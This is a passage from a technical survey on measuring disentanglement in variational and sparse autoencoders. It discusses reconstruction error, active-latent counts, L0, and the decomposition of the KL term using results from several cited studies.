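and the new decoder recovers the old ones with z₁ = (z₁′ − z₂′)/√2 and z₂ = (z₁′ + z₂′)/√2. An object at position 3 with size 1 had the code (3, 1) and now has the code (2.83, −1.41). If it moves to position 4 and keeps its size, the old code changes only in its first latent, to (4, 1). The new code changes in both, to (3.54, −2.12). Each new latent mixes the two factors equally, yet the error is the same to the last decimal place.

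The argument holds only if the decoder can undo the map. A linear decoder can undo any rotation, and a large neural network can approximately undo most smooth curved maps, so this condition is easy to meet in practice.

An even simpler example is an autoencoder with as many latents as input dimensions that copies x into z. Its error is zero, but its latents are just the original neurons, including the polysemantic ones. Karvonen and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, a sparse autoencoder of unlimited width. It could also reconstruct perfectly by storing each activation vector in its own latent, but it would explain nothing about the model.

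Any pressure towards separate latents must therefore come from another part of the training. In a sparse autoencoder, it comes from the limit on active latents. The code (3, 0) has one non-zero latent, but the rotation turns it into (2.12, −2.12), which has two. In a variational autoencoder, the pressure would have to come from the KL term, but that term also has a rotational symmetry.

### Lost factors and small factors

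Low reconstruction error shows that the code retains information about the input. The decoder receives the input only through the code, so if its reconstructions of dSprites images consistently show the right orientation, the code must contain that orientation. If a factor is missing from the code, no later processing can separate it out. Reconstruction error is therefore evidence about informativeness, the part of DCI that does not change when the code is rotated. But the error is averaged over the whole input, so a factor that changes few pixels barely affects it.

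In *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2023), Michlo, Klein and James studied how variational autoencoders depend on the differences between images. An extended version from 2022 lists the average squared pixel difference between two images that differ in a single factor. For dSprites, it is nearly 0.06 for position, 0.025 for size, 0.021 for shape and 0.017 for orientation, compared with 0.075 for two random images. The differences are more uneven in Small NORB, a set of photographs of toys. Changing only the lighting gives 0.053, almost as much as the 0.054 for a random pair, while changing only the camera's elevation gives 0.003.

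These figures allow a rough estimate of how much error losing a factor would add. A decoder that receives every factor except elevation minimizes squared error by drawing the average over all elevations. Its error is then about half the average squared difference between two images that differ only in elevation. A decoder that receives no information draws the average of the whole data set, and its error is half the average squared difference between random pairs of images. The first error is about 6% of the second, so a model could lose elevation entirely and still explain about 94% of the variance. A model that lost orientation in dSprites would still explain about 77%.

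For sparse autoencoders, the small factors are mostly the rare ones. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known feature directions, of which about 20 were active at a time. Some features appeared in roughly one input in 16 and others in only one in 300,000. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder, each with the correct number of latents and the correct L0. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

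Rarity doesn't fully explain this. When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while TopK found 99.9% of them. A direction counted as found if its cosine similarity with a decoder direction exceeded 0.8. The experiment shows that an autoencoder can reach a reconstruction score many researchers would accept and still recover almost none of the directions, but it doesn't show what would happen at 99% of variance explained.

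The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues tested what happens when the autoencoder's learning is restricted. On Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents, a normal sparse autoencoder explained 85% of the variance. One whose decoder directions had to stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting points explained 79%. They take this as a sign that good reconstruction doesn't require meaningful directions. But the restriction is fairly loose, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction. An autoencoder with completely frozen decoder directions explained 58%, so learning the directions clearly does improve reconstruction.

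O'Neill and colleagues treat reconstruction error as a sign of features that the autoencoder has not learned. They mention that the language model Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, while a sparse autoencoder with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them. To test for missing features, they fit a linear map that predicts the error vector from the original activation. If the map predicts well, the autoencoder has probably missed features that the model stores as directions. This test is more informative than the average size of the error, but it cannot show whether the features that the autoencoder did learn are separate from each other.

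O'Neill and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on medical text alone. These explained about 15–20% more variance than general-purpose ones of similar size and sparsity, which they attribute to the latents no longer being used to represent common patterns from other kinds of text. The fraction of variance explained therefore depends on the data as well as the autoencoder, and an autoencoder can explain a high fraction on general text while covering a specialist subject poorly.

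### How the choice of error affects which factors a model finds

Michlo and colleagues argue that the reconstruction loss, together with the data, contributes more to disentanglement in variational autoencoders than the KL term, which researchers usually credit. The encoder maps each image to a distribution over codes, and the KL term pushes these distributions to overlap. A code sampled for image a may then decode to image b, and the loss includes the reconstruction error between the two images. Training can't eliminate all such mistakes, but it can reduce the resulting error by placing similar images next to each other. The reconstruction loss between two images therefore acts as a distance, which Michlo and colleagues call the perceived distance.

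In the usual test images, this distance happens to track differences in the factors. A heart that moves by one pixel still covers most of its old position, so the squared difference is small, and it grows as the heart moves further. A model that places similar images together therefore also places similar positions together. When Michlo and colleagues compared distances inside a trained β-VAE with distances between the input images, they found the same pattern in both at every level they examined. The sizes of the differences also predict the order in which a model learns the factors. For dSprites, the predicted order is position, size, shape and then orientation, which matches what Burgess and colleagues observed in 2017 as they gradually let more information through the code.

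To test the explanation, Michlo and colleagues designed a data set, XYSquares, in which the distances are useless. Each 64 by 64 image contains a red, a green and a blue square, each 8 pixels wide and placed in one of 8 columns and one of 8 rows. This gives six factors and 8⁶ = 262,144 images. The grid positions don't overlap, so moving a square switches 64 of the image's 12,288 values off and another 64 on. The mean squared difference is 128/12,288, or 0.0104, whether the square moves by one column or seven. A person can easily see the factors, but squared error provides no way to order the columns.

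Michlo and colleagues trained β-VAEs and Ada-GVAEs, a variant that gets some supervision from pairs of images with shared factors, using eight values of β and two code sizes. Even in their best runs, both models had far lower MIG and DCI disentanglement scores on XYSquares than on the standard data sets. The researchers then reduced the spacing between grid positions from 8 pixels to 1, so that neighbouring positions overlapped. The number of images and the factors stayed the same, but the scores improved.

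They could also repair the problem without touching the images, by changing the loss to

L(x, x̂) + α · L(blur(x), blur(x̂))

where L is the squared error and α is 63². The blur averages each colour over a window of 63 by 63 pixels, which is wide enough for squares on opposite sides of the image to overlap a little. Nearby squares overlap more, so the distance now grows as a square moves. The original term stays in because the decoder still has to draw sharp squares. With this loss, both kinds of model scored much better on the original XYSquares.

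Changing either the distances in the data or the loss that defines them had the predicted effect, which is strong evidence that the reconstruction loss matters. Michlo and colleagues go further, calling disentanglement "largely accidental" and the focus on the KL term misplaced. This seems too strong, because their mechanism also needs the KL term to make the clouds overlap. They also note that a rotated code preserves all the distances between images, so the distances can explain why neighbouring positions are encoded close together but not why position gets its own latent.

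Michlo and colleagues could choose a blur that worked because they already knew that the factors were positions. They conclude that a researcher who wants particular factors must supply some supervision, even if only by choosing a loss under which images with similar factors are close.

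## What the number of active latents reveals

Reconstruction error does not measure how a code is arranged, so researchers usually report it with the number of latents the code uses. Variational and sparse autoencoders need different counts, and a low value means something different in each, but both counts go by names such as "active latents" or "active units".

### Two counts with one name

Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, introduced the usual rule for variational autoencoders. They reasoned that a latent with useful information about the input should change when the input changes. For each latent they took the mean μⱼ(x) that the encoder outputs for every input and computed its variance over the data set:

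Aⱼ = Varₓ[ μⱼ(x) ]

Latent j is active if Aⱼ is above 0.01. Counting the active latents gives one number for the whole model. For example, a model trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, had 19 active latents out of 50.

The main count for a sparse autoencoder is L0, the average number of latents that are non-zero on an input. Dividing L0 by the total number of latents, M, gives the average share of latents active on an input. A latent's firing frequency is the share of inputs on which it is non-zero, and a dead latent is one that never or almost never fires. The firing frequencies of all the latents add up to L0, so their average is also L0/M. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80, the average latent fires on about 0.5% of inputs.

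Suppose two autoencoders, one variational and one sparse, have ten latents each. The variational one uses the same five latents for every input and leaves the other five at the prior. The sparse one uses two latents per input, and the pair varies so that each of the ten latents is 1 on a fifth of the inputs and 0 on the rest.

| Count | Variational model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents by the variance rule | 5 | 10 |
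| L0 | 10 | 2 |
| L0/M | 1 | 0.2 |
| Dead latents | 0 | 0 |
| Latents that carry information about one input | 5 | 2 |

The variational model seems to use fewer latents than the sparse model by the variance rule, but more by L0. L0 is 10 for the variational model because none of its latents is ever exactly zero. This includes five latents that contain only noise, which are inactive but not dead. The variance rule counts all ten latents of the sparse model because each has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

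The 0.01 threshold is also arbitrary for a sparse autoencoder. If the encoder made every latent five times smaller and the decoder made its weights five times larger, the reconstructions would stay the same, but each variance would fall to 0.0064 and no latent would count as active. Asperti (2018), in *Sparsity in Variational Autoencoders*, points out that any network can rescale its latents this way, and that the KL term sets the scale in a variational model. Even without rescaling, a latent that is either 0 or 1 has to fire on more than about 1% of inputs to count as active, and many useful latents in a language-model autoencoder fire less often.

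L0 also does not show how firing is spread across latents. A sparse model with two latents that fire on every input and eight that never fire (dead latents) also has an L0 of 2. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, therefore also track firing frequency to find dead latents and latents that fire too often, both of which they regard as bad for interpretability. But the measured share of dead latents depends on sample size. A latent that fires on one token in 300,000, about as rarely as the rarest features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, has a 72% chance of never firing in a sample of 100,000 tokens.

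### Fixed and input-dependent sparsity

The variational model in the example has fixed sparsity because it uses the same latents for every input, while the sparse model has input-dependent sparsity. Lu and colleagues illustrate the difference with data that lie on two separate two-dimensional surfaces. Two latents can locate any point, but each surface may need a different pair. A code with input-dependent sparsity switches between the pairs, while one with fixed sparsity uses both pairs for every point. Inputs can also vary in complexity. A handwritten 1, for example, probably takes fewer latents to describe than an 8.

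Fixed sparsity suits data such as dSprites, where every image has a position, a size and an orientation. A small number of active latents then suggests that a few quantities describe the whole data set. A low L0, by contrast, suggests only that each input needs few latents. The whole data set may still need many thousands, as researchers expect of text.

Variational models have some flexibility in which latents they use for each input. Besides active and inactive ("passive") latents, *Be More Active!* (Bonheme and Grzes, 2021) defines mixed latents, which carry information about some inputs and match the prior for the others. A mixed latent adds noise when it matches the prior, so Lu and colleagues built VAEase, a hybrid model that suppresses this noise.

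### How a variational model switches a latent off

A latent in a variational autoencoder reduces the reconstruction error but adds to the KL term. Asperti measures the reduction by setting the latent to zero and seeing how much the reconstruction error rises, and he calls the result the reconstruction gain. Keeping the latent lowers the loss only if

reconstruction gain > β × (the latent's share of the KL term)

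Asperti tested this on a model trained on MNIST with β = 1. Eight of its 16 latents were active. He added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to one of these, training for one epoch (a full pass through the data) after each increase. He also forced the eight inactive latents to stay inactive, because the network would otherwise have compensated by reactivating one of them.

At first, training increased the latent's means so that they stood out from the noise, but this also raised its KL term. Eventually the KL term exceeded the reconstruction gain, and Asperti stopped adding more noise. The latent's standard deviation then moved quickly towards 1, its KL term fell and its reconstruction gain collapsed. When he removed the noise, the latent became active again, though this could take several epochs. Asperti does not expect such a latent to recover all its original gain, since other latents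 may have taken over part of its role.

The experiment follows only one latent in one model, but it shows the feedback clearly. As a latent becomes noisier, the decoder relies on it less, so there is less benefit to keeping its noise low. *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) reports a similar pattern without added noise, in which some latents began to carry information early in training but later lost it.

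A latent could also stay inactive because training got stuck, so Burda and colleagues tested whether the ordinary variational loss was responsible. They had also trained the same network with a second loss, which draws several codes per input and gives most weight to the draws that explain the input well, so bad draws are penalized less. The best model trained with this loss had 25 active latents. When they continued training it with the ordinary loss, the number fell to 23 and the negative log-likelihood of the test images rose from 84.78 to 86.02. When they switched a model from the ordinary loss to the second one, its active latents rose from 19 to 22 and its negative log-likelihood fell from 86.76 to 84.88. The ordinary loss therefore does switch off working latents, but the starting point also matters, because neither model reached the number of active latents that the other had started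 with.

A penalty other than the KL term can also leave some latents inactive. Clapham and colleagues got a clear division into active and inactive latents from an autoencoder with no prior and no noise, by penalising the volume that its codes occupied. But Asperti found that the inactive latents disappeared when he replaced the KL term with a penalty on the squares of the latents.

A latent stays active only if it reduces the reconstruction error enough to offset its KL penalty, so the number of active latents depends on how much each factor changes the input. Camera elevation barely changes the pixels in Small NORB, so a latent that encodes it can reduce the error only slightly, and a moderate β may be enough to make that latent inactive.

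Posterior collapse occurs when so many latents switch off that the code loses factors it should have kept ("posterior" refers to the encoder distribution). In the extreme case, every latent matches the prior. Clapham and colleagues use the term only for this extreme case, while Bonheme and Grzes use "selective posterior collapse" when only some latents switch off.

Some inactive latents may be harmless. Asperti treats a few as a sign that the code is large enough, and suggests adding latents until some are inactive. Burda and colleagues instead see inactive latents as unused capacity. They speculate that more active latents mean a richer code, because the models with more of them also had better likelihoods, but neither study measured disentanglement.

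### Means and samples

An active latent has a small σ, so its mean is nearly the same as the random draw that the decoder receives. For an inactive latent, the mean is close to 0 for every input, while the draws are standard Gaussian noise. A histogram of its means is therefore a narrow spike, and a histogram of its draws is a bell curve.

In Asperti's MNIST model, the eight inactive latents had means with a variance below 0.0002 and an average σ² of at least 0.96. The eight active ones had means with a variance above 0.94 and an average σ² below 0.06. In both groups the two numbers add up to about 1, which Asperti derives from the KL term. Their sum is also the variance of the draws, so active and inactive latents have draws with about the same variance, and Burda and colleagues' rule has to use the means to distinguish them.

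The choice between means and draws also affects measures of disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues found that the means of different latents were more correlated with one another than the draws. Since most applications use the means, this seemed to suggest that they use a less disentangled form of the code. Bonheme and Grzes examined the same trained models and traced the extra correlation to the inactive latents. They found that the active latents were equally disentangled in both forms.

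For example, suppose z₁ is active and the mean of z₂ is always 0.01 times the mean of z₁. The variance of z₂'s mean is then about 0.0001, so z₂ is inactive and the decoder ignores it. But correlation does not depend on scale, so the two means have a correlation of exactly 1. The draws have a correlation of only about 0.01, because the noise in z₂ is much larger than the variation in its mean. MIG can have the same problem when it is computed from the means. If z₁ encodes size, both latents carry the same information about size after binning, and the gap for that factor is zero. A code whose active latents are perfectly separate could therefore get a bad score.

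Bonheme and Grzes suggest removing the inactive latents before using the means, especially in models that are sensitive to correlated inputs. Clapham and colleagues found that this can slightly reduce a classifier's accuracy. They trained linear classifiers on the codes of Small NORB images, adding latents from most to least informative. With the latents rescaled to a common size, accuracy continued to rise slightly as the inactive ones were added. The inactive latents therefore carried some information. This does not show that they held factors of their own, because a linear classifier can also benefit from a nonlinear function of information that the active latents already contain.

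### Comparing the count with the number of factors

If each factor had one latent, the number of active latents would equal the number of factors, but the two numbers can also be equal in a model that isn't disentangled. For example, although Higgins and colleagues' model of dSprites had five active latents for images with five varying factors, two of those latents tracked rotation and none tracked shape.

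Angles are a common reason that the number of active latents exceeds the number of factors, because encoding an angle without a jump takes two latents. A data set with three independent angles could reasonably need six active latents.

A code can also split a factor over several latents unnecessarily, or mix several factors in each latent. Rotating a code can do both without changing the number of active latents. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, describe a code for faces with one latent each for head angle, skin brightness and hair length. After they rotate it, three latents are still active, but each mixes all three factors.

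Two factors can share one latent. If the 32 horizontal positions and 6 sizes in dSprites are numbered from 0, a latent could store 6 × position + size, and a sufficiently flexible decoder could recover both factors from it. Training would probably avoid this code, because a little noise could turn the largest shape at one position into the smallest shape at the next. Still, shared latents do occur, as in the *FAVAE* runs where a large β left all the factors in a single latent.

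Finding fewer active latents than factors is therefore more informative than finding the same number. A smooth code cannot represent five independent continuous factors in three latents without giving different inputs the same code. If there are fewer active latents than continuous factors, the code has probably lost information or encoded it very awkwardly. This test requires knowing the number of factors, so it doesn't help with unlabelled data.

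The count also doesn't reliably estimate that number. Asperti trained two networks, both with 16 latents, on images of one to three white tiles on a black background. Seven values are enough to describe any of these images: six coordinates and the number of tiles. A fully connected network had eight active latents and mediocre reconstructions, and a convolutional network, which processes images in small local patches, had 12 and excellent reconstructions. On MNIST, the same two designs had eight and 13 active latents, compared with 19 for Burda and colleagues' network. The count depends on the network as well as the data, and on the tile images, the network with better reconstructions had a count further from seven.

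We would need to compare a sparse autoencoder's L0 with the number of concepts in a typical input, which nobody knows for real text. Whether an optimal L0 exists depends on how sparsity and reconstruction trade off. Even a correct L0 would not guarantee that an autoencoder recovers the features, since three of the four autoencoders in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test had the correct L0 and width but recovered fewer than a tenth of them.

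A lower L0 can even come from worse latents, because absorption reduces the number that fire. In Gupte and colleagues' example, a text about India should activate latents for both "India" and "Asia", but an autoencoder can learn "Asia except India" instead of "Asia", so that only the "India" latent fires. Dead latents are less misleading. They are a sign of wasted capacity, but the latents that do fire may be either separated or mixed.

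### How the threshold changes the count

Burda and colleagues give two reasons for the 0.01 threshold. In every model they examined, the values of Aⱼ fell into two widely separated groups. Removing the inactive latents also changed the log-likelihood of the test data by less than 0.06 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), compared with a total of about 80 to 110. In Asperti's MNIST model, any threshold between 0.0002 and 0.94 would have given the same count of eight.

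*A Generalised Linear Model Framework for β-Variational Autoencoders* (2020) helps to explain the gap. It derives a formula for Aⱼ in a simplified model. For a Gaussian decoder with fixed spread s, and with λⱼ as the variance of the data along the j-th principal direction, the formula becomes

Aⱼ = 1 − βs²/λⱼ if λⱼ is above βs², and 0 otherwise

Take s² = 0.1 and four directions with variances of 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.42.

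| β | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₄ | Active at 0.01 | Active at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The threshold matters only in the middle row, where the fourth direction is barely above the cut-off of 0.4. Aⱼ falls between 0 and 0.01 only when λⱼ is within about 1% of the cut-off, which is rare. β and the spread s matter much more, and many papers don't state s explicitly. Two papers that use the same threshold may therefore report different counts for the same data.

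The method of estimating the means can also affect the count. *On the Necessity and Effectiveness of Learning the Prior of Variational Auto-Encoder*, a 2019 paper that uses the same 0.01 threshold, estimates each mean by averaging 1,000 draws from the encoder. For an inactive latent, the average of 1,000 draws of unit-variance noise has a variance of about 0.001, well below the threshold. With only 100 draws, the variance would be about 0.01, and the latent could be counted as active by chance.

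Rare factors are a more serious problem. Suppose a latent's mean is 0 on 99.5% of inputs and has a variance of 1 on the remaining 0.5%, where it encodes some detail precisely. The mean's variance over the whole data set is 0.005, so the rule counts the latent as inactive. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 would count it as active.

Clapham and colleagues compare three ways to identify active latents: a threshold on the KL term, the joint behaviour of the means and standard deviations, and their own proposal, the entropy of the means. Entropy does not depend on a particular prior, so it also works for autoencoders without one. They concede that no principled threshold carries over between data sets or architectures, and that entropy alone cannot reliably separate mixed latents from active ones.

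Entropy is also a poor guide to rare factors. In one of their tests with artificial data, Clapham and colleagues held a latent's variance constant while changing the share of inputs on which it varied strongly. When that share was low, so was the entropy, which they consider correct for a nearly passive latent. But a latent for a rare factor would also vary strongly on only a few inputs, so its entropy would be low too. A latent for Arabic script would fail the variance rule as well. The script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data, so a latent with the value 1 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere has a variance of 0.0013.

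## What the KL term reveals

Counting active latents divides latents into active and inactive, while the KL term measures how far each one departs from the prior. Of the three label-free measures, only the KL term depends on whether the latents are independent of one another, so it looks like the most promising evidence of disentanglement. However, it is a sum of three quantities, only one of which concerns independence, and independent latents can still mix the factors.

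### The contribution of one latent

For one Gaussian latent, the KL term is the average of log q(z|x) − log p(z) over draws from the encoder distribution. Kingma and Welling work out the two averages exactly:

average of log q(z|x) = −½ log 2π − ½ (1 + log σ²)

average of log p(z) = −½ log 2π − ½ (μ² + σ²)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the earlier formula, ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), in nats. We average it over a data set by averaging μ², σ² and log σ² over the inputs.

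An unused latent contributes 0 nats to the KL term, while one with σ² = 0.01 and a mean square of 0.99 contributes ½ (0.99 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61), or 2.30 nats. One latent in Asperti's MNIST model had similar values. Its means had a variance of 1.00 and its average σ² was 0.010, so it also contributed about 2.3 nats. The model's active latents contributed about 16 nats in total.

Rolínek and colleagues suggest thinking of −log σ as a number of significant digits. Since 2.30 is the natural logarithm of 10, the latent in the example stores about one decimal digit. Two latents with σ² = 0.1 and a mean square of 0.9 contribute 1.15 nats each, or half a digit, for the same total of 2.30. The total therefore does not show whether one latent holds all the information or several share it. Listing each latent's contribution shows how the information is divided, but not which factors the latents encode.

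### Three parts of the average

The KL term compares the encoder distribution for one input at a time with the prior. To find out how the latents relate to one another, we need the distribution of codes over the whole data set, called the aggregate posterior:

q(z) = (1/N) Σₙ q(z|xₙ)

This is the distribution we get by picking one of the N inputs at random and drawing a code for it. Its marginal for latent j is q(zⱼ).

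Chen and colleagues use these distributions to split the KL term into three parts. They multiply and divide the ratio inside the logarithm by q(z) and by the product of all the q(zⱼ):

log [ q(z|x) / p(z) ] = log [ q(z|x) / q(z) ] + log [ q(z) / ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ) ] + log [ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ) / p(z) ]

The additions cancel, so the equation holds for every input and code. Averaging the left side over inputs and codes gives the KL term. On the right, the first average is the mutual information I(x; z), or how much the code reveals about which input went in. The second is the total correlation, which is the KL divergence from the joint distribution of the latents to the product of their separate distributions. It is zero only when the latents are independent. (It refers to the encoder's random draws, and the total correlation of the means can be different.)

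The last average simplifies because the prior treats the latents as independent, so p(z) is also a product. It becomes a sum with one KL divergence per latent, which measures how far that latent's overall distribution differs from its prior. The result is

KL term = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ) ) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

Four simple codes show how little we can learn from the total KL. Assume the factors are independent standard Gaussians and the data is unlimited. In the first code, the single latent has σ² = 0.01. In the other three, both latents have σ² = 0.1. Each latent's overall variance is 1, so it matches the prior and the mismatch is zero.

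| Code | Mutual information | Total correlation | Mismatch with prior | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor in one latent | 2.30 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Two factors, each in its own latent | 2.30 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |
| The same factor in two latents | 1.47 | 0.83 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Two factors, mixed equally in both latents | 2.30 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |

When both latents hold the same factor, their correlation across the data set is 0.9, which gives a total correlation of −½ log(1 − 0.9²) = 0.83. The code carries less information because the second latent mostly repeats the first. This duplication is visible in the decomposition but not in the KL term alone. But the second and fourth codes have the same value in every column, although one is perfectly disentangled and the other is thoroughly mixed.

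In *ELBO surgery*, Hoffman and Johnson (2016) had earlier split the KL term into the mutual information and a remainder, KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), which combines the total correlation and the mismatch. They measured both parts on MNIST.

| Number of latents | KL term | Mutual information | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

The mutual information stops rising because it cannot exceed log N. For 60,000 images that is 11.0 nats, enough to identify which image was encoded. Any KL term above 11.0 nats on this data set, including the 16 nats in Asperti's model, must therefore include some total correlation or mismatch.

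Hoffman and Johnson take the large remainder as a sign that the encoder has difficulty matching the prior, but the limited number of images could also explain much of it. When the mutual information is near its cap, each image has its own small region of the latent space, and 60,000 small regions leave most of a ten-dimensional Gaussian empty. The aggregate posterior would then differ from the prior even if the encoder had drawn the regions' centres from the prior. Each latent's marginal distribution would look smooth, so nearly all the difference would count as total correlation. An exact calculation on the training set can therefore give a high total correlation for latents that would be independent with more data.

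Total correlation is also hard to estimate during training, because q(z) depends on every input. A code drawn for one image is usually very unlikely under the encoder distributions of other images, so if a random batch leaves out the original image, the estimate of q(z) is far too low. Chen and colleagues always include that image and reduce its weight to compensate, though their estimate is still biased. Kim and Mnih instead train a second network to estimate the total correlation, but Chen and colleagues note that this method tends to underestimate it.

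### Why independence is not enough

Chen and colleagues claim that the penalty on total correlation explains why β-VAEs disentangle. To test this, they built the β-TCVAE, in which β multiplies only the total correlation, and trained it and the ordinary β-VAE on dSprites and on computer-drawn faces. For each value of β, they averaged the total correlation and the MIG over 40 random initialisations. Settings with a lower average total correlation had a much higher average MIG in the β-TCVAE, but the relationship was weaker in the β-VAE. Averages hide the differences between individual runs, so the result does not show that we could use total correlation to choose the better of two trained models.

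At the same total correlation, the β-TCVAE generally had the higher MIG, so total correlation cannot fully explain its advantage. The mixed code in the fourth row above shows why. Independent Gaussians with equal variance stay independent when rotated, so mixing them by rotation does not change the total correlation.

For other distributions, the total correlation can distinguish a separated code from a rotated one. Suppose two independent factors are spread evenly over a range, like the positions in dSprites, and the encoder adds almost no noise. The total correlation is 0 if each factor has its own latent and 0.31 if the code is rotated by 45 degrees. But the rotation also makes each latent's distribution more bell-shaped, which lowers the latents' combined mismatch with the prior by the same amount. The total correlation and this mismatch add up to KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), which the rotation does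 not change because a standard Gaussian prior is the same in every direction. The ordinary KL term weights both parts equally, so it does not favour the separated code. This may be one reason why putting extra weight on the total correlation alone worked better.

Even that extra weight cannot rule out curved mixtures. Locatello and colleagues describe how to build them from any set of independent continuous latents by stretching each latent until its distribution is Gaussian, rotating the result, and reversing the stretching. The new latents are still independent and have the same individual distributions, but each mixes several factors.

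When the factors are correlated, a code that mixes them can have a lower total correlation than one that separates them. For example, if two Gaussian factors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, a nearly noiseless code with one factor per latent has a total correlation of 0.14. A code that stores their sum and difference mixes the factors in both latents, but its total correlation is 0 because the sum and difference are independent.

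Chen and colleagues tested milder dependence on faces that varied only in pose, where the most common pose was four times as frequent as the rarest. The β-TCVAE could still find a disentangled code in every version of the data, though uneven sampling made this less likely overall. Mild dependence therefore does not necessarily prevent disentanglement, but it does mean that a disentangled code has a total correlation above zero.

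### Whether rotating the code changes the loss

The exact cancellation in the uniform example is part of a more general result. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) proved in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* that rotating the code does not change the β-VAE loss, whatever the value of β, if the prior is an isotropic Gaussian (one with the same variance in every direction) and the encoder can rotate its noise along with its means.

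To see why, let the encoder output a full covariance matrix S, which records the noise variance of each latent and how the noise in different latents varies together. With a standard Gaussian prior and M latents, the KL term for one input is

½ ( ‖μ‖² + tr S − log det S − M )

Here tr S is the total variance of the noise, and det S depends on the volume of the noise cloud. A rotation R changes the mean to Rμ and the covariance to RSRᵀ. It preserves the length of μ, the total variance and the volume, so the KL term stays the same. If the decoder first reverses the rotation, the expected reconstruction error stays the same too.

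Rolínek and colleagues prove the same invariance, so the disagreement is only about whether the theorem applies to the encoders people use. Those encoders output a single σ for each latent, so S is diagonal and the noise in each latent is independent of the noise in the others. Kingma and Welling chose this form for simplicity and noted that their method does not require it.

Suppose two latents have noise variances of 0.01 and 0.1. After a 45-degree rotation, both have a variance of 0.055, and their noise has a correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value. A diagonal encoder cannot produce correlated noise, so it cannot carry out the rotation that the theorem requires. If both variances are 0.01, the noise has the same variance in every direction, so the rotation does not change it.

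Mathieu and colleagues acknowledge that a diagonal encoder can favour some codes over others. But they go further than their theorem allows in concluding that, even when the encoder's latents are independent, β only controls how much the codes of different inputs overlap.

Another test of the prediction used dSprites, the FactorVAE score and 100 networks for each setting. With an isotropic prior, raising β did not improve disentanglement. Priors with unequal variances gave better scores at the same reconstruction loss, and letting the model learn those variances improved the scores further. This supports the idea that breaking the rotational symmetry improves disentanglement. However, scores varied widely between networks, so changing the prior does not guarantee good disentanglement in any one run.

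### How a diagonal encoder chooses directions

Rolínek and colleagues argue that a diagonal encoder breaks the symmetry in a useful way. They illustrate this with a decoder that turns two latents, x and y, into three outputs:

(x, y) → (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y)

Raising x by 1 moves the output by (4, −3, 5), which has a squared length of 50. Raising y by 1 moves it by (1, 1, −1), with a squared length of 3. Independent noise in the two latents therefore adds an average squared error of

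50σₓ² + 3σ_y²

For active latents with small σ², fixing the KL term fixes the product σₓ²σ_y², because rotation does not change the length of μ. If the product is 0.0001, the error is smallest, at 0.245, when both latents contribute equally to it, with σₓ² = 0.0024 and σ_y² = 0.041. The encoder stores x more precisely than y because x matters more to the output.

If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the squared lengths become 30.5 and 22.5. Both latents now matter about equally, so the encoder gains little by making one noisier than the other, and the smallest possible error is 0.524. To get back to 0.245, the encoder would have to reduce its noise enough to add 0.76 nats to the KL term. An encoder with a full covariance matrix would avoid this increase by correlating the noise.

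The same reasoning extends to more latents. At a fixed KL term, the smallest possible error depends on the product of the lengths of the decoder's columns, where each column lists how the outputs change as one latent moves. Rotating the code changes these lengths but not the volume of the box that the columns span, so the product is smallest when the columns are perpendicular. The columns of a linear decoder then line up with the principal directions of the data, if the variances along those directions differ. A nonlinear decoder does something similar near each code, so Rolínek and colleagues describe the variational autoencoder as performing principal component analysis locally.

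They tested this by comparing diagonal encoders with one that could output a full covariance matrix. Their disentanglement score is a version of MIG adapted to continuous factors. The second column measures how far the decoder is from having perpendicular columns, with 0 as the ideal. These are the results on dSprites:

| Model | Disentanglement | Distance from perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal encoder | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.76 ± 0.08 |
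| VAE with β = 1, diagonal encoder | 0.21 ± 0.10 | 1.08 ± 0.15 |
| β-VAE, full covariance | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 1.73 ± 0.14 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 1.62 ± 0.03 |
| Random decoder | – | 1.86 ± 0.11 |

Without the diagonal restriction, the β-VAE did little better than an autoencoder with no KL term. This is strong evidence that the disentanglement came from the shape of the encoder's noise, not from the KL term alone. But even the best models averaged only 0.33, so the restriction is far from guaranteeing separate factors.

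Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, worked out when the restriction breaks the symmetry. If all the latents have different noise variances, the only rotations that a diagonal encoder can follow are those that reorder the latents or flip their signs. If two latents have equal variances for every input, the encoder can still rotate those two freely. For a Gaussian decoder with unit variance, they derive the approximate best covariance as

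S = ( I + JᵀJ / β )⁻¹

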